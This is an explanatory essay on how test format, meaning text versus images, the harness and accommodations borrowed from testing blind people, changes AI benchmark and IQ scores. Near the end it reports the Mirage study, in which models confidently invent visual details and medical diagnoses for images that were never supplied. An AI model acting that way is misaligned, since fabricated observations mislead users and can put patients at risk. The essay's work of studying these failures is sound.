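# How the Format of a Test Changes What It Says About an AI System

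## An intelligence test described as if to a blind person

Researchers and companies measure AI systems with tests, many of them borrowed from human exams and puzzles. The score depends on both the system's ability and the test's format, which includes whether the task is presented as a picture or as text, whether the system answers with a letter or a paragraph, and what software delivers the question and collects the answer. Changing the format can change the score a lot, even when the system stays the same.

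Early in 2024 Maxim Lott, who writes the newsletter Maximum Truth, gave several AI chatbots visual IQ tests, and all of them failed. One was the free online *IQ Test* from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. It has 35 puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes with one left empty, and the test-taker chooses which of six shapes completes the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4 fell below 85, the lowest score on the scale, so it got no score. Lott noticed from its answers that GPT-4 had sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread, so it was unclear how much of the failure came from bad reasoning and how much from bad vision.

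Lott put all 35 puzzles into words, aiming to describe each one precisely enough for a smart blind person to draw it. Every chatbot took the verbal test twice in March 2024. GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers, an estimated IQ of 85. Anthropic's Claude 3, which came out while Lott was writing up the results, scored above 100, the human average, and Lott announced it as the first AI to do so. Lifeboat Foundation's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024) includes Lott's summary that AIs score better when they get "special accommodations", as if they were blind.

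Some of the other chatbots still scored below 85, so Lott extended the scale downward. Each correct answer at the lower end was worth three IQ points, so he subtracted three points for each further mistake. Someone who guesses among six options on each of the 35 puzzles gets 5.83 right on average. That is 7.17 fewer than GPT-4 got, which gives a score of 85 − 3 × 7.17, or 63.5. This is the *chance level*, the score to expect from random guessing. An "IQ" of 64 on this scale is therefore no evidence of any reasoning, though it could be misread as a sign of weak reasoning. Over two sittings, GPT-4 got 26 of 70 questions right, well above the average of 11.7 for guessers, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3.1.

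### The same puzzles in words and in pictures

The experiment grew into a running scoreboard on Lott's website, *Monitoring Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, better known as Tracking AI. The site quizzes chatbots daily, including with an IQ test. It uses the Mensa Norway puzzles and a private set, kept offline so that models are unlikely to have seen the questions in training. Some models appear twice, once for taking the test as text and once for taking it as images, which the site labels "vision". The vision entries are *vision-language models*, which accept both images and text.

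In April 2025, the gap between scores on the verbal and picture versions was wide. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gave Tracking AI's figures for OpenAI's o1 Pro, which scored 36 points lower on the picture version. Dogra's *IQ of AI* (2025) listed December 2025 Mensa Norway scores for three newer models in both forms. The most recent pair of scores is from July 2026. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, put versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, including the vision version, at 136 on the private test.

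| Date | Model | Test | Text | Images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o1 Pro | Mensa Norway | 122 | 86 | CryptoSlate |
| April 2025 | o1 Pro | Tracking AI's private test | 107 | 97 | CryptoSlate |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Mensa Norway | 141 | 111 | Dogra |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Mensa Norway | 141 | 123 | Dogra |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Mensa Norway | 147 | 135 | Dogra |
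| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Tracking AI's private test | 136 | 136 | ETtoday |

If each puzzle is still worth three points, o1 Pro solved about twelve fewer of the 35 Mensa puzzles when the format changed, GPT-5.2 Thinking about ten fewer and GPT-5.2 Pro about four fewer. Image scores have risen quickly. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) lists the vision version of GPT-4o at 63 in the 2025 results, the same as a random guesser on Lott's scale. A year later, the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro shared first place at 145, so no text version in that ranking scored higher. For the strongest models, then, pictures of this kind were largely no longer an obstacle by mid-2026.

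It is less clear why the older models did worse with pictures. CryptoSlate suggested that training a model on images as well as text may make its reasoning less efficient. Dogra gave a simpler explanation: the model must interpret the shapes before it can reason about them, and one mistake in the interpretation makes the answer wrong. Lott observed that GPT-4 applied sound logic to a misread picture, which fits Dogra's explanation better. Total scores can't show which explanation is right. The April 2025 figures are averages over seven runs, and Tracking AI released no measure of their spread, so a difference as small as o1 Pro's ten points on the private test may be partly due to chance.

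A gap between "verbal" and "visual" scores may have nothing to do with format. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 18 somewhat older models by Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues. The best models reached an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual ones. But the text questions included synonyms and analogies, while the visual ones required the models to rotate shapes or count figures hidden inside a larger drawing (every model scored zero on the counting). The 22-point gap therefore combines a difference in format with a difference in the skills tested. Lott's comparison is more informative about format because it uses the same puzzles in both formats.

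### Construct, interface and the two ways a test goes wrong

Psychologists call the ability that a test is meant to measure its *construct*. For the Mensa puzzles, this is plausibly the ability to infer a rule from examples. The *interface* is everything between the system and the task: the form of the input, the form of the answer and the software that carries both. Lott changed one part of the interface, the *modality*, which is the kind of signal that carries information, such as text, image, sound or touch. The answer was still a letter from A to F.

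The software part of the interface is called the *harness*. It runs a model through a task by sending observations, keeping or discarding the history, offering tools and passing on actions. Even a plain questionnaire needs one. CryptoSlate reported that the harness for Tracking AI's opinion questions repeats the prompt up to ten times if a model refuses to answer, and records the latest successful reply. If the harness on an ability test stopped after one refusal and marked it wrong, a cautious model would lose points however well it reasoned.

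Modality matters because software converts text and images differently before the model starts reasoning. A model processes *tokens*, the units into which software converts text or patches of an image. For text, a program splits the sentence into words and fragments of words and looks up a list of numbers for each. For an image, a common method is to cut the picture into small squares and have a neural network turn each square into a similar list, so that both kinds of token can go in one sequence. A picture 640 pixels square, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, yields 40 × 40 = 1,600 patches, though some models merge neighbouring ones. The words "black circle" take only a few tokens and name the shape and colour explicitly. In the picture, the circle's edge may cross a dozen patches, none of which contains a whole circle, so the model has to put the shape together before it can compare it with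 the one in the next box.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) calls this the foundational criterion for any measurement. A test can fall short of it in two ways that matter here. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores caused by something the test was not meant to measure. If the test is meant to measure the ability to infer rules, the points GPT-4 lost by misreading shapes are an example. *Construct underrepresentation* is a test's failure to cover part of the ability it is meant to measure. Caban treats this as a problem of content validity and cites an extreme case, an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions in which none covered self-replication or evading human oversight.

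The two conflict in Lott's experiment. If the construct is *visual* reasoning, meaning the ability to look at a pattern and see how it continues, then perceiving the shapes is part of the ability, and a verbal version leaves that part out. The same rewording fixes a fault under one definition of the construct and creates one under the other, so nobody can judge whether it is fair before deciding what the test is for. Examiners who adapt exam papers for blind candidates face the same decision.

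### Two opposite errors

An interface barrier makes a capable system look weak. GPT-4 had no score on the pictures but scored 85 on the descriptions, so anyone who saw only the first result would have underrated its reasoning. The contrast was starker for GPT-4o. In April 2025, CryptoSlate reported its Mensa score as 95, or roughly 16 correct answers, when its vision version was doing no better than chance.

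The opposite error makes a weak system look capable, because something other than the ability being tested supplies the right answer. The Mensa Norway puzzles are public, so a model may have seen them, or discussions of them, during training. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on them and 116 on the private test. Familiarity may explain part of that 20-point gap, but CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* describes the private test as harder too, and the gap can't be neatly divided between the two causes. Flaws in the task itself can also inflate scores. Caban reports a benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

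The person who rewrites the test in words can also help the solver. In Mensa Norway's worked example, all the shapes are black and each row repeats a single shape, which is the whole rule. A sighted solver has to notice the repetition, but someone who describes a row as "black star, black star, black star" has already pointed it out by repeating the same words. Measuring how much a description gives away requires experiments. Careful wording can reduce the help but probably cannot eliminate it, because describing a picture means deciding which features to mention.

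A little algebra shows why the gap between text and image scores cannot separate these effects. Let *A* be the score that a model's reasoning alone would earn, *b* the points it loses by misreading pictures, and *h* the points it gains from the description. The image version then scores *A* − *b* and the text version *A* + *h*. The gap is

(*A* + *h*) − (*A* − *b*) = *b* + *h*.

GPT-5.2 Thinking's 30-point gap could come entirely from bad vision (*b*), entirely from the help the description gives (*h*), or from any mixture of the two. GPT-5.6's equal scores are more informative, because if neither *b* nor *h* can be negative, both were close to zero for that model on that test. But words can also make a puzzle harder. The model has to keep track of a long account of where every line and dot sits, and if that lowers its score, *h* can fall below zero and cancel a real weakness in vision.

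### Why the IQ figure does not carry over

An IQ is a statement about rank among people. On the usual scale, a person who gets *x* questions right has an IQ of

100 + 15 × (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the average number right in a reference group and *s* is the standard deviation in that group. Both numbers belong to one form of one test, given under set conditions. Lott's figures allow a rough reconstruction for Mensa Norway. If each question is worth three points, *s* is 5, and if 13 correct answers earn 85, *m* is 18. An IQ of 100 thus stands for about 18 correct answers by people who looked at the pictures for up to 25 minutes.

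Lott's chatbots read descriptions instead, and no reference group of people had done the same. Most people would probably find the verbal form harder, since they would have to sketch or imagine each grid before starting on it. Assuming the same spread of scores, the same 13 correct answers would give GPT-4 an IQ of 103 if people averaged 12 on the verbal form, but 73 if the descriptions gave so much away that people averaged 22. The 25-minute time limit raises a similar difficulty, because it constrains people but has no obvious equivalent for a machine that reads the whole question at once.

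Giving the model the original pictures restores the intended questions but does not make scores at the top of the scale reliable. Mensa Norway gives no score above 145 and warns that its test is no substitute for a professional one. Yet CryptoSlate put GPT-5.4 Pro at 150 in April 2026, and by September an AI had reached full marks at 151, according to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). Lott's three-point rule gives the same figure for a perfect paper (85 + 3 × 22 = 151). The 151 appears to be a linear extrapolation beyond the published scale, and comparing it with a percentage of humanity adds nothing to the fact that the AI solved all 35 puzzles. The raw count is also safer at the lower end, where 13 correct answers out of 35 on Lott's wording can fairly be compared with another model's count on the same wording.

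## How human testing accommodates blind people, and how far the comparison carries to AI

In the United States, the professional rules for adapting tests appear in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists. The current edition, from 2014, distinguishes two kinds of change. An *accommodation* removes a barrier and leaves the construct intact. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) quotes the full definition, under which accommodated scores should be comparable enough to pool with everyone else's. A *modification* also changes the construct, so its scores mean something different.

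Whether a change to a test is fair depends on what the test is meant to measure. In *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, Lovett (2023) gives the example of a high school student with a significant visual impairment whose school provides someone to read a US history exam aloud. This is fair because the examiners want to test the student's knowledge of history, and print is only a way to present the questions. Lovett calls the abilities a test is meant to measure *target skills*, and those a person needs just to take part *access skills*. An accommodation should make up for missing access skills but never for missing target skills.

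Suppose the student's next test is in *decoding*, the skill of turning printed letters into words. If someone reads the words aloud, the student has nothing left to decode, so even a student who cannot read might get full marks. Reading aloud is therefore a modification in the decoding test, although the same help is an accommodation in the history exam.

Tests of reading comprehension fall in between. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what American students know, allows questions to be read aloud in other subjects but not in reading, according to *Rethinking Standardization* (2025). It also lets some students dictate their answers, but not in writing tests. Sireci (2004), in *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests*, argued that reading a passage aloud probably turns a test of reading comprehension into one of listening comprehension,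 and advised against combining the two sets of scores. But a research review by NCEO, the US National Center on Educational Outcomes, reported that reading aloud did not change the skill being tested. Part of the disagreement is over whether "reading comprehension" should include decoding the written words, which is a question of definition that no statistic can settle. If it does include decoding, reading the passage aloud removes part of the skill being tested.

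Lott's verbal version of the Mensa puzzles is likewise an accommodation if the test is meant to measure inferring rules, and a modification if it is meant to measure visual reasoning. But choosing a definition doesn't show whether the two versions give comparable scores. Lovett points out that testers often don't know this about adapted tests, and treats it as a question for evidence.

### How examiners check an adapted test

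One check looks for individual questions that the new format has made harder. A question may be suspect if braille readers do worse on it than print readers *who did equally well on the test as a whole*. Psychometricians call such a difference *differential item functioning*, and it is the usual statistic for spotting biased questions. The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts both groups into bands by total score, compares them within each band and combines the results into one odds ratio:

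α = Σ (*A*ₖ*D*ₖ / *N*ₖ) / Σ (*B*ₖ*C*ₖ / *N*ₖ).

In score band *k*, *A* and *B* are the numbers of print readers who got the question right and wrong, *C* and *D* are the corresponding numbers for braille readers, and *N* is the total. An α of 1 means the question is equally hard for both groups. If 80% of print readers and 60% of braille readers get it right in every band, their odds of success are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so α is about 2.7.

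Stone, Laitusis and colleagues (2010), in *Using Differential Item Functioning to Investigate the Impact of Testing Accommodations*, applied this method to state English tests in grades 4 and 8. They compared students without disabilities, who took the standard form, with blind and visually impaired students, who took the test in braille or large print. Only one question in each grade showed a large difference, and both favoured the students without disabilities. Other questions showed moderate differences, some favouring each group. The researchers had also tried to predict which questions would cause trouble, but their predictions were unrelated to the results, so inspecting a question is a poor substitute for trying it out with students.

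Pictures are harder to adapt than prose. *Differential Item Functioning on the Braille Edition of SAT-M* (Bennett, Rock and Novatkoski, 1988) examined the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Several kinds of question functioned differently for blind students, especially those with figures and those where estimating a length or area by eye helps to rule out wrong answers. But some questions of the same kinds functioned normally, and blind and sighted students may have learned different things, so the researchers could not say how much of the difficulty came from the format. This study is a closer precedent for AI puzzles than the English tests are.

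Because the method matches people by total score, it also can't detect a disadvantage that affects every question equally. If braille lowered every reader's marks by a tenth on each question, braille readers would fall into lower score bands, and no single question would stand out.

Average scores might reveal such a handicap, but they also depend on who is in each group. Bennett, Rock and Kaplan (1985), in *The Psychometric Characteristics of the SAT for Nine Handicapped Groups*, found that visually impaired students' mean scores were generally comparable to those from national administrations. NCEO's 2026 fact sheet, *Braille*, even includes a study in which blind high school students reading braille outscored sighted students reading print in social studies. That result doesn't show that braille makes social studies easier, because the blind students may have been stronger students or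 better taught. Three of the fact sheet's eight studies examined braille's effect on scores, and they found either a benefit or no effect.

### Differential boost

A more direct check is to give people the test with and without the change. In 1994 the measurement specialist S. E. Phillips proposed asking whether people without disabilities would benefit as well. If they would, the change may simply make the test easier. Rodriguez and Thurlow trace how this idea became the *differential-boost* hypothesis in 2000: a good accommodation raises the scores of those who need it and leaves other people's alone. A looser version from 2005, the interaction hypothesis, allows everyone to gain something, as long as those who need the change gain more. The quantity of interest is

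differential boost = (gain of those who need the change) − (gain of everyone else).

If having a reader raises the average score of visually impaired students by 12 points and that of their classmates by 2, the differential boost is 10 points. If both groups gain 12 points, the differential boost is zero, and Lovett recommends checking again whether using a reader affects the target skills. If it doesn't, examiners could offer a reader to everyone.

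Buzick and Stone (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation*, pooled 19 studies of schoolchildren. Hearing the test raised the reading scores of students with disabilities by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, equivalent to about 8 points on the IQ scale. Their mathematics scores rose less. Reading scores may have risen more because reading tests contain more print, and so present a bigger barrier, or because having the test read aloud spares students more of the work it is supposed to measure.

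We can't use differential boost to decide between those explanations, because it shows that a change helps some people more than others but not whether those people were weak in access skills or target skills. In the decoding test, the students with the worst decoding would gain most from hearing the words, so the differential boost would be large even though the change would be a modification.

The same limit applies to AI. GPT-4 did better when Lott put the Mensa puzzles into words. To calculate a differential boost, someone would have to give the verbal puzzles to sighted people too. If those people did worse with the words than with the pictures, the descriptions would not have made the puzzles easier for everybody. But the descriptions could still have given GPT-4 the help it most needed, by picking out the features that matter.

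### Tests built for touch

Some tests cannot be fully adapted for blind people. Riverside Insights, which publishes the CogAT reasoning test for schoolchildren, explains in *Why Isn't CogAT® Offered In Braille?* that most of the test's questions are too visual to put into braille. From grade 3 upward, a teacher can read the verbal section aloud to a blind student, but not the other sections. This keeps the remaining questions fair, but the student gets no score for the other kinds of reasoning, a problem called construct underrepresentation.

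The alternative is to design a test for touch, as the psychologist T. Ernest Newland did with the Blind Learning Aptitude Test, which came out around 1970. Blind children feel patterns of raised dots and lines and look for the one that differs from the rest, or the one that completes a series or grid. The patterns are not braille characters, so a child does not need to know braille. The puzzles resemble the Mensa ones, and the child still has to explore each figure and discover which features matter. With Lott's descriptions, the chatbots did not have to do this. Newland also compared blind children with other blind children, which avoids applying norms from people who took a different test.

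Lopez, Goodridge and colleagues (2020) describe how they adapted the 1939 Mental Cutting Test in *Preliminary Validation of a Spatial Ability Instrument for the Blind*. In the original test, people see a drawing of a solid block with a plane passing through it and work out the shape of the cut surface. The researchers considered raised-line drawings and verbal descriptions, but judged that neither would convey all the detail of a three-dimensional object. Instead they 3D-printed the blocks for people to hold, and provided the possible answers as raised graphics or in large print. They removed the time limit because people have to explore an object piece by piece when they use touch. They also divided the questions into two forms of 12.

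To balance the forms, they tried the questions on 68 blind and low-vision people. Then 22 students took each form, and 21 took both. The average scores were 67% and 65%, and scores on the two forms had a correlation of 0.85. The test therefore gives consistent results, at least in this small group. But it may not measure the same thing as the original, because people who hold the block can turn it in their hands instead of having to turn it in their mind, as they would with a drawing. The researchers acknowledge that this makes rotation a physical process, though they argue that the test keeps the other parts of the construct, such as cutting and proportion. As a test of mental rotation, it is a modification. The same problem arises when an AI model can run a program to rotate a shape.

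Students who chose large print scored significantly higher than those who chose raised graphics, and Lopez and colleagues suggest that the two formats may be separate tests. Fingers pick up less fine detail than eyes, and some of the wrong answers differed only slightly from the right one. But the students picked their own format, so the two groups probably differed in eyesight and experience as well. AI evaluators can avoid this problem by giving both formats to the same model.

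### What blind people know about appearance

Lott wanted descriptions that a smart blind person could draw from. A language model reading them is in a different position from a blind person, who has much more to go on than words. Blind people handle objects, move through rooms and know from experience what "above", "behind" and "the same shape" mean.

Blind people also know a good deal about things they have never seen. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people who had been blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people find colour the easiest of these features to put into words, so if the blind participants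 had simply memorised other people's descriptions, colour should have been one of their best subjects. Their answers suggested that they had inferred an animal's appearance from other facts, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

Spatial reasoning does not require sight either. In *Mental rotation by the blind* (1976), Marmor and Zaback had people feel pairs of shapes at different angles and judge whether they were identical or mirror images. Sighted people doing this task with pictures take longer as the angle between the shapes grows, which suggests that they turn one shape in their minds until it lines up with the other. People who had been blind from early in life showed the same pattern by touch, but they were slower and made more mistakes than blindfolded sighted people or people who had lost their sight later. Lee and Lim note in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical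 Manifestation of Language* (2024) that other research on imagery in people born blind has had mixed results.

Text alone also carries a lot of information about the senses. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. The ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities, and the colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a limit when they compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models agreed with people best on qualities unrelated to the senses, less well on sensory ones and worst on those related to moving the body. A model trained only on text lacks the experience of bodily movement that blind people have.

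Lee and Lim argued that language models have a deeper deficit. They gave models ten tasks about how language looks or sounds, such as telling sentences with a stray capital letter from those without, or rhyming words from non-rhyming ones. The models saw 50 labelled examples and then sorted new cases into two groups, so guessing would score 50%. Six leading text-only models averaged between 44.8% and 60.4%. Larger models, more examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference or lowered scores. The researchers compared the models to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who knows every fact about colour vision but has lived only in a black-and-white room.

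Blindness is a poor description of this failure. A blind person who reads braille can find a capital letter, because braille has a sign for it, and can hear a rhyme. The models receive tokens, which often stand for whole words, so they have no direct access to the letters inside. They also had to discover the sorting rule from examples, so the task tested reasoning as well as sensory knowledge. The deficit was also not permanent. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on images as well as text, scored far higher, though Lee and Lim could not explain why.

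GPT-4, the model in Lott's first experiment, could also take images as input. It misread the Mensa puzzles but got some information from the images. A person with poor eyesight, whose examiner replaces the small print with a spoken description, might be a closer comparison than a blind person.

### Blind or short-sighted?

Researchers have also used the comparison with blindness to criticize models that are supposed to see. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four leading vision-language models a kind of eye exam called BlindTest. Its seven tasks were ones that people find trivial, such as saying whether two circles overlap or which letter in a word has a red oval around it. The researchers generated the pictures by computer so that they could vary the sizes, gaps and line widths, and they asked each question in two wordings.

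| Task | Chance level | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Name the circled letter | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
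| Count the paths between two stations on a map | 33% | 49% | 58% |
| Mean | 24% | 58% | 78% |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggested that this happens because many models extract visual features from the picture before taking the question into account, and then pass those features to the language model. A person asked about the gap between two circles looks at the gap, but such a model may already have lost that detail by the time it processes the question. BlindTest did not test this hypothesis directly.

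An early version of the paper's abstract compared the models' vision to that of a short-sighted person or, at worst, to "an intelligent person that is blind making educated guesses". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, found the failures interesting and useful to know about, but thought they did not justify the conclusion. He pointed out that language models were also bad at counting the letters in a word, and that this did not make them useless. The version published at a conference later that year kept the title but dropped the comparison from its abstract.

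The paper's data support Willison. Someone guessing blindly would name the circled letter about 6% of the time, and the models averaged 79%. GPT-4o's answers about the two circles are even stronger evidence, because a blind guesser's accuracy would not depend on the size of the gap between them. GPT-4o was right 96% of the time when the gap was half a circle's diameter, but only 18% when it was a twentieth. It apparently saw the circles but could not make out a narrow space between them, so "short-sighted" fits much better than "blind".

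If a model cannot see at all, its correct answers on visual tests must come from something other than the pictures, such as clues in the wording. Larger or simpler pictures may be a fair accommodation for a model that sees coarsely. The models tested were from 2024, and their scores are weak evidence about models from late 2026, some of which do as well with Mensa's pictures as with descriptions of them.

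### Performance and competence

These comparisons rely on a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, what a person or system can do in principle, and *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers often overlook this distinction when they compare people with machines. A machine may fail because of a limit on what it can take in or put out, and a person under the same limit might fail too.

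Firestone recommended making comparisons between people and machines fairer by putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or adapting the task to each. One example involves adversarial images, which have been altered slightly to make a computer misclassify them. People usually classify these images correctly, but when they saw them for less than a tenth of a second, they started to make some of the computer's mistakes. Part of the original difference between people and machines had therefore come from how long people could look.

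In Hu and Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), the obstacle is an *auxiliary demand*, something a task requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Developmental psychologists have long worried about these demands in tests of young children, who may understand an idea but not the question. Hu and Frank measured the same abilities in language models in more and less demanding ways. To test grammar, for instance, a researcher can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. A less demanding method is to check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. The models did worse under the more demanding methods, and the drop was greatest for smaller models and those with less training. A demanding format can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between small and large models.

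Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, describe two ways of judging machines too much by human standards. One is to take a failure as proof that an ability is missing, without considering auxiliary demands and other obstacles. The other is to dismiss a success because the machine did not do the task the way a person would. On their view, a model that solves a Mensa puzzle from a list of coordinates, with nothing like a mental picture, could still have the ability to infer rules.

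This line of argument risks excusing every failure a model makes. Anyone who blames the format therefore has to show that the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed, and that the new version doesn't give away the answer. Lott showed the first for GPT-4, but not the second.

A different objection is that a truly general system should cope with an awkward format. It came up in a debate about ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver studies pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Language models have usually received each grid as rows of digits, so two cells that touch vertically can be dozens of tokens apart. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas repeated a comparison heard at an AI conference, that giving these flat grids to a language model is like expecting people to reason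 in four dimensions. Grid size alone made the puzzles harder for the models but not for people.

The comparison is probably too generous to the models. Nobody grows up with four-dimensional objects, but models do train on text that includes tables and pictures made of typed characters, as anokas concedes. A better comparison, which a reader of the post suggested, would be to give people the puzzles as a string of numbers. This is Firestone's proposal to put the machine's limits on people. If people also did badly, the models' failures would be weaker evidence about how well the models reason.

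anokas also gave the opposing view, that it is reasonable to expect an artificial *general* intelligence to handle such problems however they arrive. The same argument returned in the dispute over whether the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 are fair to AI. It has a parallel in human testing. Lovett warns that an accommodated score may not predict how someone will do in places where the accommodation is unavailable, such as a future job. A law graduate who needs a laptop to write the bar exam will have one at the office, so the accommodated score is the relevant one. A company that wants an AI agent to work with diagrams and crowded screens can't count on someone being there to describe them, and for that purpose it should test the agent on the pictures.

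## Experiments that remove the image

A test full of pictures may not measure vision, because a model can score well without using the pictures if the words of the questions are enough to answer them. To check for this, researchers ask the same questions with the images withheld and compare the two scores. They call the score without images a *no-image baseline* or blind score. Related experiments swap the image for a caption or switch off a robot's camera, but here the model gets nothing in the picture's place.

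Researchers have tested programs without the image since the early days of visual question answering, in which a program answers written questions about pictures. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* that the creators of an early dataset, VQA, published scores for programs that read only the question. They also report that on another dataset, Visual7W, programs given only the question and the possible answers were competitive with programs that also had the image.

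### Putting a number on the difference

Let *S* be the share of questions a model gets right with the images and *S*₀ the share it gets right without them. Two simple measures are

gain from the image = *S* − *S*₀

share of the score retained = *S*₀ / *S*.

A model that scores 80% with the images and 50% without them gains 30 points from the images and retains 62.5% of its score. The retained share can overstate how much the model can answer without the images, because some of it comes from guessing. If each question has four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, which is 31% of the 80% score.

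A correction for chance removes this luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Then *S* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the chance-corrected score:

*k* = (*S* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

In the example, the correction lowers 80% to 73% and 50% to 33%, so the model retains 45% of its corrected score. The correction is larger for yes/no questions, where *c* is 50%. A model whose score falls from 75% to 50% on these questions retains two-thirds of its raw score but none of its corrected score.

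The formula assumes that the model always answers. A model that declines to answer without an image can score below *c*, which makes its corrected score negative. The chance level also isn't always one divided by the number of options. VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning with videos of indoor scenes, and Brown and colleagues found that the right answer to more than half of its counting questions is 2. For those counting questions, always answering "2" is a fairer baseline than guessing at random.

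### Models that describe missing pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) examined what models say when a picture is missing before looking at scores. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting, and attached no images. The models they tested, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, rather than asking for the picture. The paper calls these answers *mirages*. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

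When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' own chat apps detected missing images much more often than their models did through a programming interface. That advantage disappeared when the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that there was one attachment.

An experiment on medical images used the same line. It asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Across all five, the model reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal findings. The line was false, so the prompt partly caused the model's mistake. But software that handles attachments can accidentally create the same situation when an upload fails, and the user would then get a diagnosis that wasn't based on any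 image.

### How much of the score survives

Asadi and colleagues then tested four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images. MMMU-Pro has college-level questions in 30 subjects. Video-MMMU and Video-MME use videos. VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine more broadly. The prompts stayed the same in both conditions, so they still told the models to answer from an image.

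Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. The result for MMMU-Pro is notable because its designers started with an older test, MMMU, and removed questions that text-only models could answer.

These shares are not corrected for chance. That matters most for VQA-RAD, whose 430 test questions all have yes/no answers. If a model gets 75% of them right with the images, random guessing would get about 50%, or two-thirds of that score. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions each model got right without the images, which is enough to calculate corrected figures. Of these benchmarks, MMMU-Pro had four options per question in their version, and the other two had five.

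| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Gain | Share retained | Share retained, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 21.6 | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 16.7 | 75% | 64% |
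| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 39.9 | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 17.7 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 18.6 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 36.7 | 47% | 25% |

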